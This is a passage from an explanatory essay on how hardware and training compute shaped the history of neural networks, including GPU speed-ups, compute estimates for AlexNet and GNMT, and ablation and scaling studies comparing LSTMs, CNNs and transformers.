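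CPUs also contain a lot of circuitry that neural networks don't need. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (Dean, 2019) lists the features that engineers added over 40 years to make general programs run fast, such as circuits that guess which instruction will come next. A neural network repeats a few simple operations in a fixed order, so there is little to guess. It also tolerates low-precision arithmetic, which needs much smaller circuits.

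Engineers knew this early, and several groups built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s. The Connection Machine of 1985 ran many operations in parallel, but Hooker writes that it favoured logic programs, the dominant approach to AI at the time. Its maker went bankrupt after losing its funding from the US military's research agency. Some neural-network chips of the 1990s looked promising, but every design change required a new chip, and there was no mass market to cover the cost.

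Moore's law also made special chips a poor investment, because buyers could wait for faster ordinary computers instead. Dean puts the doubling time of CPU performance at 1.5 years between 1985 and 2003. At that rate, CPUs would catch up in five years with a special chip that started out ten times faster, and Hooker estimates that designing a new chip takes two to three years.

Graphics processors (GPUs) did not have this problem because video game players paid for their development. Drawing a scene and training a neural network both require doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, so GPUs happened to suit neural networks. Hooker calls this a fluke. She notes that a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

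CPUs could train networks with several layers, but slowly, and larger networks took longer. LeCun's group trained LeNet-5 without GPUs, and banks used it. Hooker goes too far when she writes that training such networks on CPUs "simply wasn't possible".

### What graphics processors added

Thompson and colleagues report that moving neural networks to GPUs at first made them 5 to 15 times faster, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. They quote a 2009 judgement that the networks of the time were "too slow for large-scale applications".

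In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues found that their GPU program ran small networks a little over 10 times faster than an optimised CPU version, and the largest networks more than 60 times faster. Small networks gained less because their weights fitted into the CPU's fast memory and they used only part of the GPU's capacity. One pass through the NORB images took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU.

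Training on NORB took about five passes through the data, so one experiment took an afternoon on a GPU and would have taken a week on a CPU. Cireşan and colleagues trained their best NORB network 100 times from different starting weights to measure how much the results varied, which takes about 12 days on one GPU and two years on one CPU. They would almost certainly not have tried this without GPUs, and they would have known much less about which designs worked.

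A GPU does not speed up the training of a very small network. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit reader and trained it in 90 seconds on a laptop CPU. The same program ran more slowly on one of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre GPUs, because the network was so small, and updated its weights so often, that there was almost nothing for the GPU to compute in parallel. Researchers with GPUs in 1989 would have needed bigger networks to benefit from them.

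According to Dean, CPU speed doubled every two years between 2003 and 2010. At that pace, CPUs would have needed about ten years to match the GPUs' 35-fold speed-up, so GPUs gave neural networks in 2012 roughly the speed that CPUs might have reached in 2022. CPUs would have taken even longer, because their progress slowed sharply after 2010.

GPUs were fast well before most people could use them to train neural networks. The backward pass was especially awkward to program. In the obvious method, each unit sends its error signal back to all the units that feed it, but then many parallel threads try to add to the same number in memory and have to wait for each other. Cireşan and colleagues instead had each unit collect its error from the units it fed, which avoided the waiting but required the program to work out which units those were.

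They also had trouble checking the program, because the GPU's arithmetic was too imprecise for the usual test of changing a weight slightly and measuring how the error changed. Instead, they trained the same network on both machines and checked that the results agreed after trillions of operations. Their cards were from a new generation with an extra layer of fast memory, which simplified the code. A small group without their skills probably could not have used GPUs for large CNNs much before 2011.

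### AlexNet on the 1989 workstation

The 1989 digit reader shows what an ordinary research machine could train. LeCun and colleagues trained it with 23 passes through 7,291 digits, or 167,693 image presentations. According to Karpathy, processing one image took about 64,000 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). That figure is plausible, since the follow-up network used larger images and had 98,442 connections.

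Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that keeps a database of AI systems, uses the same factors as the earlier estimate for the follow-up network, 2 for the operations in a multiply-add and 3 for training. The total is therefore

167,693 × 64,000 × 2 × 3 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Training took three days, so the workstation averaged about 250,000 FLOP/s. The run used a typical amount of compute for its time. The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010, and extending it back to 1989 gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, close to the run's total of about 6.5 × 10¹⁰.

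OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first multiplies about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image by 1.2 million images, 90 passes through the data, and the same factors of 2 and 3, which gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second uses the hardware. Two GTX 580 cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in five and a half days at a third of that speed. The one-third is an assumption, but the two estimates agree closely.

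At 250,000 FLOP/s, 5 × 10¹⁷ operations take 2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 64,000 years.

AlexNet used about 7.8 million times as much compute as the digit reader, which is just under 23 doublings. At one doubling every 20 months, that growth would take 38 years, so a network of AlexNet's size would have arrived in 2027. Even at 17 months per doubling, the fast end of the range, it would take 32 years, but AlexNet appeared 23 years after the digit reader.

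The table breaks down the factor of 7.8 million by source. The CPU figure is based on Dean's doubling times and the assumption that the pace of 2003 to 2010 continued to 2012. The last column shows how many years each factor would have taken at the old pace.

| Source of the growth | Factor | Years at one doubling per 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Faster CPUs, 1989 to 2012 | about 14,600 | 23 |
| GPU instead of CPU | 35 to 60 | 9 to 10 |
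| Two processors instead of one | 2 | 1.7 |
| Run of 5.5 days instead of 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Unexplained | 2.4 to 4 | 2 to 3.4 |

GPUs account for most of the 15 years by which AlexNet beat the old trend. The second card and the longer run together added about three years. The rest probably comes from the starting point, because the 1989 run used its machine poorly. The follow-up digit network, also trained on a Sun workstation for about three days, ran at 0.7 million FLOP/s, nearly three times as fast as the 1989 run. If that is a fairer measure of a workstation of the time, it accounts for almost all of the remaining years.

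On these figures, no researcher could have trained AlexNet on a workstation in 1989 or 1999. But few researchers would have tried to train a network with 50 weights per training image on one machine, and the calculation doesn't cover larger computers or methods that need less computation to reach the same accuracy.

### A supercomputer in 1997

The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories to simulate nuclear weapons. It cost tens of millions of dollars and ran a standard test at a little over 10¹² FLOP/s. At that speed, training AlexNet would take 5.8 days, about as long as it took on Krizhevsky's two gaming cards fifteen years later. In theory, a machine that could train AlexNet existed in the year the LSTM appeared in a journal.

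A real run would have been much slower, because the standard speed test consists of a kind of arithmetic that supercomputers do especially well. OpenAI typically assumes that training a neural network uses 17% of a CPU's peak speed, and at 17% of 10¹² FLOP/s the run would take 34 days. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, even GPUs usually fall well short of their peak because memory often can't deliver data as fast as the chip could process it, and chips that share a job have to wait for data from each other.

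Communication delays would have been severe on a machine with thousands of processors. Krizhevsky's program updated AlexNet's weights after every 128 images, about 840,000 times in all. To finish within a week, the processors would have had to combine their updates to 60 million weights more than once a second. Updating after larger groups of images would have reduced communication, but very large groups require special training methods. Even between 2012 and 2014, according to OpenAI, few teams had the software to train on many GPUs, and most results used between one and eight.

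Access was a bigger obstacle. A laboratory that simulated nuclear weapons would not have lent its machine for a month to someone testing an unfashionable approach to image recognition. The researcher would also have needed more than one run, because nobody knew AlexNet's design in advance. At 34 days per run, they could have tried ten versions a year, and they would not have had a million labelled photographs to train them on.

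Companies had enough computing power well before 2012. Epoch AI lists two language models from 2007, KN-LM and SB-LM, that used about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on 400 and 1,500 processors, respectively. Both used more computation than AlexNet, so by 2007 a company could devote this much computing to a single model if it expected the result to be useful. But these models counted word sequences, which splits easily into independent pieces, so the same machines might not have trained a CNN efficiently.

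The main change between 2007 and 2012 was in who could do such a run. In 2007 it took 400 processors in a company's data centre, and by 2012 a doctoral student could do it on two gaming cards. A company that believed in CNNs could probably have trained a network of AlexNet's size five years earlier, but most people who believed in them worked in universities and had to wait until the hardware was cheap.

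### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

The calculation so far assumes that matching AlexNet's accuracy requires AlexNet's design and training method. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later image networks on ImageNet until each reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of their own copy of AlexNet, and counted the operations this took. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It used half as many operations per image and reached that accuracy in 4 passes through the data instead of 90.

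The table shows how the time needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy changes if 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP is divided by 44. The mid-1990s workstation row uses LeCun's figure of 10 million FLOP/s. The 2011 desktop's CPU is assumed to be 35 to 60 times slower than a GTX 580.

| Machine | AlexNet's own recipe | With 2019 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 1989 | 64,000 years | 1,450 years |
| Workstation, mid-1990s | 1,600 years | 36 years |
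| Supercomputer, 1997, at 17% of test speed | 34 days | 19 hours |
| CPU of a desktop computer, 2011 | 1 to 2 years | 9 to 15 days |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 5.5 days | 3 hours |

With the 2019 methods, a researcher in 2011 could have matched AlexNet on a desktop computer without a GPU. Desktop computers of the early 2000s were perhaps ten times slower, so the run would have taken three to five months on one, or a few weeks on a small cluster. This suggests that better methods could have brought the result forward by most of a decade, if someone had labelled the photographs. They could not have brought it forward to 1989, because even with these methods the run would have taken 1,450 years on the hardware of that time. Even a mid-1990s workstation would have been far too slow.

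The factor of 44 is uncertain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a gain of 30. But they did little to tune the newer networks to reach this modest accuracy quickly. They smoothed the schedule by which the weight updates shrink during training, which often raised the measured gain two to four times, and they expect that more tuning could only raise it further. They also count only the final training run, which leaves out the computation used to discover the method.

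Finding more efficient methods could itself take a great deal of computing power. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain in efficiency to several ideas, including residual connections, batch normalisation and networks with fewer connections. The last step, which made EfficientNet 1.8 times as efficient as the network before it, came partly from architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best. One early search at Google trained 12,800 candidate networks, and OpenAI estimates that it used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 4,000 times as much as AlexNet. EfficientNet came from a different search, but a researcher in 2003 could not have run either. Thompson and colleagues also suspect that improvements in methods may depend on increases in computing power.

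However, Hernandez and Brown point out that their measurement starts from AlexNet, which was already a big improvement on earlier systems. Enlarging an older system until it matched AlexNet might have taken far more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They think the first system to achieve something new may use a hundredth as much computation as a scaled-up predecessor, or even less, though nobody has measured this for AlexNet. The 64,000 years may therefore be too short for the 1989 methods, although it may be too long for the best methods anyone could have used.

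### The same calculation for translation

Hernandez and Brown use an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for training GNMT on the public English-to-French data, about 280 times AlexNet's total. OpenAI puts the production version at about 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, though this is partly a guess. Google had 100 to 1,000 times more data for that version and went through it once instead of about ten times, so training took 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI used a factor of 32, the geometric middle of that range.

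Even the smaller total was beyond any computer of 1997. A workstation running at 10 million FLOP/s would have needed about 440,000 years. ASCI Red would have needed more than four years at its full test speed and 26 years at 17% of it. A single network from Sutskever and colleagues' 2014 system is a fairer target for the LSTM's early years. OpenAI estimates that training one took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. ASCI Red would have needed three months for that at full speed and a year and a half at 17%. No one in 1997 could have trained a competitive LSTM translator, and very few could have trained AlexNet.

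By 2007 the gap had narrowed considerably. SB-LM, a language model from that year, used about a sixth of the compute of one 2014 translation network. So a company could probably have trained such a network a few years before 2014, although spreading the training over thousands of CPUs would have been hard.

GNMT's timing closely fits the growth of training compute. Training it took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about eight doublings from AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷. At the post-2010 pace of one doubling every 6 months, that growth takes four years, from 2012 to 2016. At the earlier pace of one every 20 months, it would have taken more than 13 years. The match is partly luck, since both compute figures are rough and Google could spend more than most. But it supports the view that an LSTM translator of this scale depended on the rapid growth in training compute that began around 2010.

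Google also had to run its networks for the public. Dean recalls that, around 2012, its engineers estimated that running a better speech recogniser, built on a deep neural network, on CPUs would require doubling the number of computers in Google's data centres. They assumed that people would use speech recognition much more once it worked better. This estimate led Google to design the TPU. According to Dean, the first version ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the time.

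### Why recurrent networks gain less from GPUs

A GPU is fast when it can do many calculations at the same time. In a CNN, a filter's response at one position in an image doesn't depend on its response at another, so the GPU can compute all the positions in a layer together. An LSTM needs the contents of its memory cell after the fourth word of a sentence before it can start on the fifth, so a 25-word sentence takes 25 steps in sequence, however many circuits the chip has.

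Within each round, a GPU can still do many operations at once. By Epoch AI's formula, an LSTM layer with *M* cells and *N* inputs needs about 8 × (*N* + *M*) × *M* FLOP per word, which is 16 million operations with 1,000 cells and 1,000 inputs. But the layer has about 8 million weights, and for a single sentence the GPU uses each of them only once per word, so it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. A CNN's filters are small, and each filter weight applies to many positions in the image, so the GPU can fetch it once and reuse it.

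Programmers get around this by processing many sentences side by side, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. This works best when the sentences have similar lengths, because otherwise the short ones leave parts of the chip idle until the longest is finished. Sutskever and colleagues grouped sentences by length and doubled their training speed. The method is less useful when a person is waiting for a single translation, and GNMT translated more slowly with a GPU than on CPUs alone.

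Adding GPUs runs into the same kind of limit. Sutskever and colleagues gave each LSTM layer its own GPU, so one layer could work on the next word while the layer above handled the current one, but their eight GPUs were only 3.7 times as fast as one.

The transformer of 2017 has no recurrent layers, so during training a GPU can process all the words of a sentence at once. It also needed fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown estimate that it matched GNMT's English-to-French score with a ninth of the compute, and the 2014 system's with one sixty-first. Compared with a single 2014 LSTM, the reduction would be nearer 12-fold, because their figure for the 2014 system is about five times OpenAI's estimate for one network. This is presumably because the published result averaged five networks. In Hooker's terms, the LSTM did badly in the hardware lottery even after GPUs arrived, because it suited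 them less well than the transformer, which appeared within a year of GNMT's launch.

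## Experiments that rerun or take apart the old networks

Estimates of computing power show which networks the old machines could have trained, but not how well those networks would have worked. Finding that out requires rebuilding the old designs and training them. Several groups have done this since 2012, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the number of training examples, the activation function or a single gate. Researchers call a test that removes or swaps one part of a network an ablation.

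### The 1989 digit reader with 2022 methods

In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit reader to see how much he could improve it with 33 years of later research without making the network slower to use. He published the work on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and students can repeat it with the notebooks in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*.

He first had to reproduce the original. The post-office digits had apparently disappeared, so he made a substitute from MNIST, shrinking its images to 16 by 16 pixels and drawing 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The 1989 paper also left out some details, including some of the network's connections, so he had to guess them. His copy misread 82 of the test digits, while the original misread 102. On the training digits, his copy made 45 mistakes and the original only 10, so the two networks are similar but not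 identical.

Karpathy then made four changes, each on top of the last. The 1989 network compared its outputs with targets of +1 and −1. He first switched to the usual modern method, in which the outputs give a probability for each digit and training raises the probability of the right one. The network then overfit, learning all 7,291 training digits while its test errors rose slightly, from 82 to 87.

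Next he replaced plain gradient descent with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and pulls the weights gently towards zero. That cut the errors to 72. Then he shifted the training images at random by up to one pixel and trained for 60 passes instead of 23, which left 43 errors. Finally he added weak dropout before the largest layer, replaced tanh with ReLU and trained for 80 passes, which reduced the errors to 32.

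Shifting the images removed 29 of the 50 errors he eliminated. This is a way to get more out of too little data, and LeCun and colleagues were already training on distorted digits by 1998. ReLU alone gave the old network no substantial gain, as expected, because vanishing gradients do little harm in a network of four layers.

Karpathy also tried the simplest alternative, which was to leave the 1989 design alone and give it about seven times as many digits.

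| Version | Training digits | Test errors (of 2,007) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 | 4.09% |
| With modern methods | 7,291 | 32 | 1.59% |
| With more data | 50,000 | 54 | 2.74% |
| With both | 50,000 | 24 | 1.25% |

(Two of the error counts are one lower than the percentages imply, probably because the program rounded down.)

Both improvements required more computation. Training with the modern methods takes nearly four times as long, which would have stretched the original run from three days to almost twelve. For the test with seven times the data, Karpathy trained for 100 passes through 50,000 digits. That is about 30 times as many image presentations as in 1989, and it would have taken the Sun workstation three months. A team with that much data in 1989 would also have needed a much faster computer to get the full benefit.

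Karpathy's final error rates are probably a little too low, because he judged every change on the same 2,007 test digits and had no separate set for choosing between versions. The error counts also depend on which digits are in the test set. A network that makes 82 errors on average will typically make about nine more or fewer on another sample of 2,007 digits, so the difference between 82 and 87 errors could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 82 and 32 is too large for that.

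After the fourth change, Karpathy tried a few more ideas, including a tiny transformer for images, but none of them helped. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. Results from the 1990s support him. By 1998 LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.95% on MNIST, with tanh units and no dropout. It had six times as many weights as the 1989 network, larger images and 60,000 training digits. The test images differ, so this is only loosely comparable with Karpathy's 1.25%. But on digits, more data and computing power seem to have reduced errors for LeCun's group in nine years at least as much as 33 years of better methods could for a network of the original size.

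### AlexNet without some of its parts

Recognizing digits is an easy task, and the 23-year lag ended with AlexNet, a network that classified photographs. The AlexNet team tested the network by removing one part at a time. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the results mostly as top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong.

| What the team removed | Increase in top-1 error (percentage points) |
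|---|---|
| One of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 |
| Half of the filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 |
| Colour changes to the training images | over 1 |
| Overlap between pooling neighbourhoods | 0.4 |

Response normalisation scales down a unit's output when units in neighbouring feature maps respond strongly at the same position. The colour changes slightly alter the tint and brightness of each training photograph, since lighting doesn't change what an object is. In overlapping pooling, each pooling unit summarises a 3 by 3 patch of values, and the patches are two steps apart, so neighbouring patches overlap by one row or column.

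No part in the table accounts for more than about a quarter of AlexNet's lead over the best earlier published system. The fairest comparison of top-1 error uses the 2010 contest's test set, the only one with public labels. AlexNet got 37.5% of those images wrong, while the earlier system, which like the 2012 runner-up relied on hand-designed descriptions of image patches, got 45.7% wrong. That is a lead of 8.2 points, and the effects of all five parts total about 6.5. If those effects simply add up, a much plainer AlexNet would still have won narrowly.

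The figure for halving the filters is probably too low an estimate of the effect of network size, because the smaller network was still much more than half the size of the original. It kept the full-size last convolutional layer and fully connected layers, which hold nearly all the weights.

The table also leaves out ReLU, because the team measured only its effect on training speed. They found a sixfold speed-up over tanh in a four-layer network trained on the small CIFAR-10 images. They chose the best learning rate for each version separately, so the comparison is fair, but they note that the ratio depends on the network. If AlexNet itself had trained six times more slowly, each run would have taken about a month instead of five to six days. A single run of that length would have been feasible, but developing a network takes many runs.

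"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" gives no accuracy figures for AlexNet without dropout or without its cropped and mirrored training images, and reports only that the network overfitted substantially in each case. The paper's ablations therefore rank the minor parts well but show little about the most important ones.

AlexNet's lead was larger on a bigger collection. The team also trained a version with one more layer on half of an earlier ImageNet release, which had 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. This version misclassified 67.4% of test images, against 78.1% for the best published result, a gap of 10.7 points. It had nearly four times as many training images as the contest version but also ten times as many categories, so it is unclear which widened the gap.

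### What ReLU was worth in photographs and computing power

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, filled some of these gaps. They used CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and shrank the photographs to 128 by 128 pixels so that a network trained in a day on one GPU. Smaller images lowered the accuracy of three well-known networks by about 6 points each but didn't change their ranking. The table shows some of the results, this time as top-1 accuracy, so higher is better.

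| Version of the network | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard: ReLU, 1.2 million photographs | 47.1% |
| Tanh instead of ReLU | 40.1% |
| Average pooling instead of max pooling | 43.5% |
| 800,000 photographs | 43.8% |
| 400,000 photographs | 39.3% |
| 200,000 photographs | 30.5% |
| Half as many filters per layer | 41.6% |
| A quarter as many filters per layer | 25.6% |
| Twice as many filters per layer | 53.3% |
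| Four times as many filters per layer | 56.3% |
| Batch normalisation added | 49.9% |

Replacing ReLU with tanh lowered accuracy by 7 points. Discarding two thirds of the training photographs lowered it slightly more, and halving the number of filters, which cuts the computation to roughly a quarter, lowered it slightly less. On this network, using ReLU instead of tanh therefore helped as much as having almost three times as much data or a little over four times as much computing power.

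Schmidhuber argues that nobody needed ReLU to win vision contests, and his group's tanh networks did win four. But on ImageNet, losing 7 points by giving up ReLU would have erased most of AlexNet's 8.2-point lead. AlexNet might then have beaten the older methods by a point or so, as the winners of the 2010 and 2011 contests had done, and most of the field might have taken little notice. The 7-point figure probably overstates the value of ReLU somewhat, because Mishkin and colleagues trained every version on the same schedule, which suited ReLU, and tanh networks learn more slowly.

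Batch normalisation, which dates from 2015, also made the logistic sigmoid usable. Without it, the sigmoid network's training error never went down, but with it the network reached 47.5%, slightly more than ReLU without batch normalisation. Someone who had thought of batch normalisation in 2005 could have kept the sigmoid.

The same figures suggest that a much smaller AlexNet would have lost its lead. The network lost 5.5 points with half the filters and 15.3 with about a third. If AlexNet had behaved the same way, its 8.2-point lead would have vanished at between a quarter and an eighth of its computing power. At the old pace of one doubling every 20 months, that is about three to five years of progress. So AlexNet's approach might have beaten hand-designed methods a few years earlier on an ordinary budget, but not a decade earlier. This estimate is rough because small networks might do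 better with settings chosen for them, and AlexNet's own test found a smaller loss from cutting filters.

The amount of training data mattered in a similar way. With a third of the photographs, the CNN would have lost nearly all of its lead, although the older methods would also have done worse with fewer examples. Correct labels mattered too. When Mishkin and colleagues gave 32% of the photographs wrong labels, accuracy fell to 40.1%, about the same as with 400,000 correctly labeled ones. This gives some support to Li's decision to have several people check every ImageNet picture.

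They also combined all the improvements that required no extra computation, including better pooling, a newer activation and a smoother schedule for shrinking the weight updates. Together, these four years of refinements raised CaffeNet's accuracy from 47.1% to 53.0%, a little less than the sum of the separate gains. VGGNet, a much deeper network from 2014, reached 65.1% on the same small images without any of them, 18 points above the original CaffeNet, but it needed far more computation. They didn't train a full-size VGGNet because it would have taken a month on a GPU.

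### The LSTM without some of its parts

Researchers have examined the LSTM more thoroughly than AlexNet. Greff and colleagues compared the standard 2005 design, which has a forget gate and peepholes and is trained with the full gradient, to eight variants that each differ from it in one respect. They tested the networks on labeling frames of recorded speech, transcribing handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales.

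A variant can look bad just because its settings don't suit it. "LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey" therefore trained 200 networks for each combination of design and task, with randomly chosen settings such as the number of memory cells and the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. This made 5,400 networks in total, and the paper compared only the best tenth of each group.

None of the eight variants did significantly better than the standard LSTM. Two did significantly worse on all three tasks, one without the forget gate and the other without the output activation, the tanh that squashes a cell's content before it leaves the cell. Greff and colleagues suspect that without this tanh, a cell's content can grow and disrupt the rest of the network. Removing the input gate or the output gate hurt performance on speech and handwriting but not music.

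Other parts turned out to be optional. The LSTM worked about as well without peepholes, or with a single gate that both let in new content and erased the old. The 1997 design included extra connections between all the gates, which later versions dropped. Putting them back added nine weight matrices, but didn't improve results on speech or handwriting and made them worse on music.

The best speech network mislabelled 29.6% of the frames, compared with 26.9% for the best earlier result. The best handwriting network got 9.26% of characters wrong, compared with a previous record of 11.5%, though the data were prepared differently. The music results were the weakest. The best network there had a log-likelihood of −8.38, compared with a record of −5.56, where closer to zero is better. These networks were respectable but not the strongest of their day, which is acceptable in a study that compares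 designs with each other.

The 1997 LSTM therefore lacked the forget gate, one of the architecture's two most important parts. Gers and colleagues introduced the gate for endless streams, which have no signal for when the network should start afresh. But it also mattered in these tests, where every recording, line and chorale had a clear beginning and end.

The variant without a forget gate is not the 1997 network, however, because it has peepholes and trains with the full gradient. The tests didn't include the truncated gradient that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used, so they can't show how much the 2005 switch to the full gradient helped. All the networks had one LSTM layer, or two side by side reading in opposite directions, with at most 200 cells each. The tests therefore didn't measure the effect of depth, which mattered so much for translation.

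The learning rate explained more than two thirds of the variation in results from one setting to another, which may be the most useful result for the history. Within a wide range, up to a factor of a hundred, its exact value hardly mattered, but outside that range the network did badly. A newcomer who tried an LSTM in 2000 with a poor learning rate could easily have concluded that the design didn't work. Momentum made no real difference. Clipping the gradients, which had helped other recurrent networks, made the speech results worse.

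If no single change could improve the LSTM cell, its design was essentially complete by the early 2000s. Translation still needed attention, residual connections and word pieces. These change how a network uses its LSTM layers, not the cell itself, and none of them is among the eight variants.

### Small tests and large differences

Tests on small networks can mislead if two designs benefit differently from size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training LSTMs and their successor, transformers, at many sizes on ordinary web text. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million, all far fewer than the 384 million in the 2014 translation network.

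They measured each network's loss, which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they estimated this part at 1.9. The rest shrinks steadily as training compute *C* grows:

loss − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α)

α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which means that ten times more compute cuts the avoidable loss by about 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. These reductions compound, so the gap widens with every tenfold increase.

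The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Both ratios come from curves fitted to the results. Using the individual training runs gives 5.9 for the first. The second probably depends on the fit even more, because the LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at several times the compute used to train the largest LSTM, which was about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb.

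Gundlach and colleagues also extended the curves far beyond their experiments. They estimate that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer would have made training about 77 times as efficient at the scale common in 2017 and 352 times as efficient at the scale of 2023, about 10²² FLOP. The second figure is very sensitive to small errors in α because 10²² FLOP is some 100,000 times the compute of their largest LSTM run. They estimate that all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 made training 3,360 times as efficient, but if the difference between the two values of α were a quarter larger or smaller, that figure could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

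The comparison may also have put the LSTM at a slight disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. They used a single LSTM layer because two did worse at these sizes, but GNMT succeeded with eight. The LSTM's training signal also went back only 32 pieces of text, while the transformer could learn from all 128 in each sequence. Better settings might shrink the gap or even change the slope.

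Still, the direction is plausible, and it implies that small experiments can understate how much better one design is than another. The transformer was a useful improvement in the smallest runs, but a far larger one in bigger runs. The same may have happened to CNNs, which only matched support vector machines on digits in 1998 but beat the older methods by 8 points on photographs in 2012.

Ablating parts one at a time can also exaggerate how much they contribute together. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and replaced four of its newer parts with the 2017 versions. Multiplying the parts' separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but replacing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because nothing around it fits. AlexNet's separate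 ablations may exaggerate in the same way. If so, the five parts in the earlier table contributed less than 6.5 points together, and a plain AlexNet would have won by a larger margin than the sum suggests.

### Recurrent networks rebuilt in 2025

The gap between LSTMs and transformers could mean that reading text one word at a time works poorly at large scale, or only that the classical LSTM is not the best recurrent design. Two groups have tested the second possibility by training redesigned recurrent networks at sizes that nobody tried in 2016.

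Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared transformers with the xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM. The team has a stake in the result, since it includes Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and several employees of NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. They trained 672 networks of 80 million to 7 billion weights, on as many as 2 trillion tokens of text. At every amount of training compute from about 10¹⁸ to nearly 10²³ FLOP, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer.

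This seems to contradict the result for the classical LSTM, but the networks differ in design and the tests in text length. The xLSTM uses new memory cells that a GPU can train in parallel, and it alternates them with ordinary layers as a transformer does. A transformer relates each word to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Beck and colleagues trained on sequences of 8,192 pieces, where attention takes up a good share of the computation. An xLSTM's computation grows only in proportion to the length, so the same amount of computation can train a larger network. The best-sized networks of both kinds had about the same loss when they had the same number of weights, so the xLSTM's advantage comes mainly from having more weights for the same amount of computation. With sequences of 128 pieces, as in the tests on the classical LSTM,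 the xLSTM would save little computation.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, stayed closer to the old cell and addressed its main weakness on GPUs, which is that it has to process words one after another. The program instead guesses the memory after every word at once and then corrects all the guesses together.

The corrections use Newton's method, a standard way of solving difficult equations by replacing them with simpler straight-line ones, solving those, and repeating. The simpler equations still form a chain from the first word to the last, but each link is now only a multiplication and an addition, so the links can be combined in any grouping. The GPU merges neighbouring links in pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on, which takes 9 rounds for 512 words. Three corrections were always enough in the tests, for a total of about 27 rounds instead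 of 512 steps. The program does more arithmetic in total but wastes far less time, and it ran up to 665 times faster than the ordinary method.

To reduce the computation this required, Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM. Each cell's gates receive only that cell's own output, instead of the outputs of all the cells as in the standard version, and the ordinary layers between the LSTM layers mix information across cells. They also used a single gate to control both what enters a cell and what is erased from it, a variant that had not hurt performance in the 5,400 runs.

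They trained an LSTM with 6.8 billion weights this way and compared it with a transformer of about the same size. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely choices that would match the network's uncertainty about the next piece of text. The LSTM's perplexity was 9.16 and the transformer's was 9.55. Mamba2, a 2024 recurrent design with a simpler memory update, did better than both, at 8.62. On a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question, all of them scored between 23% and 27%, about the same as guessing, so we can learn little about capable models from the comparison.

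If the run followed the usual guideline of about 20 training tokens per weight, it took around 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to OpenAI's estimate for the production version of GNMT. The largest LSTM experiments of 2025 thus used roughly as much compute as Google may have used nine years earlier, and far less than the largest transformers.

The speed-up is somewhat relevant to the hardware lottery. LSTMs ran badly on GPUs partly because nobody had the right algorithm for them. The algorithm's core step, pairwise merging, goes back to at least 1986, so a programmer in 2016 might have managed something similar. But the network around the new cells borrows heavily from transformers and Mamba, and the cell itself is simpler than the one Google used in GNMT. Nobody knows whether eight layers of GNMT's LSTM would have kept up as well.

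### What the tests would have cost at the time

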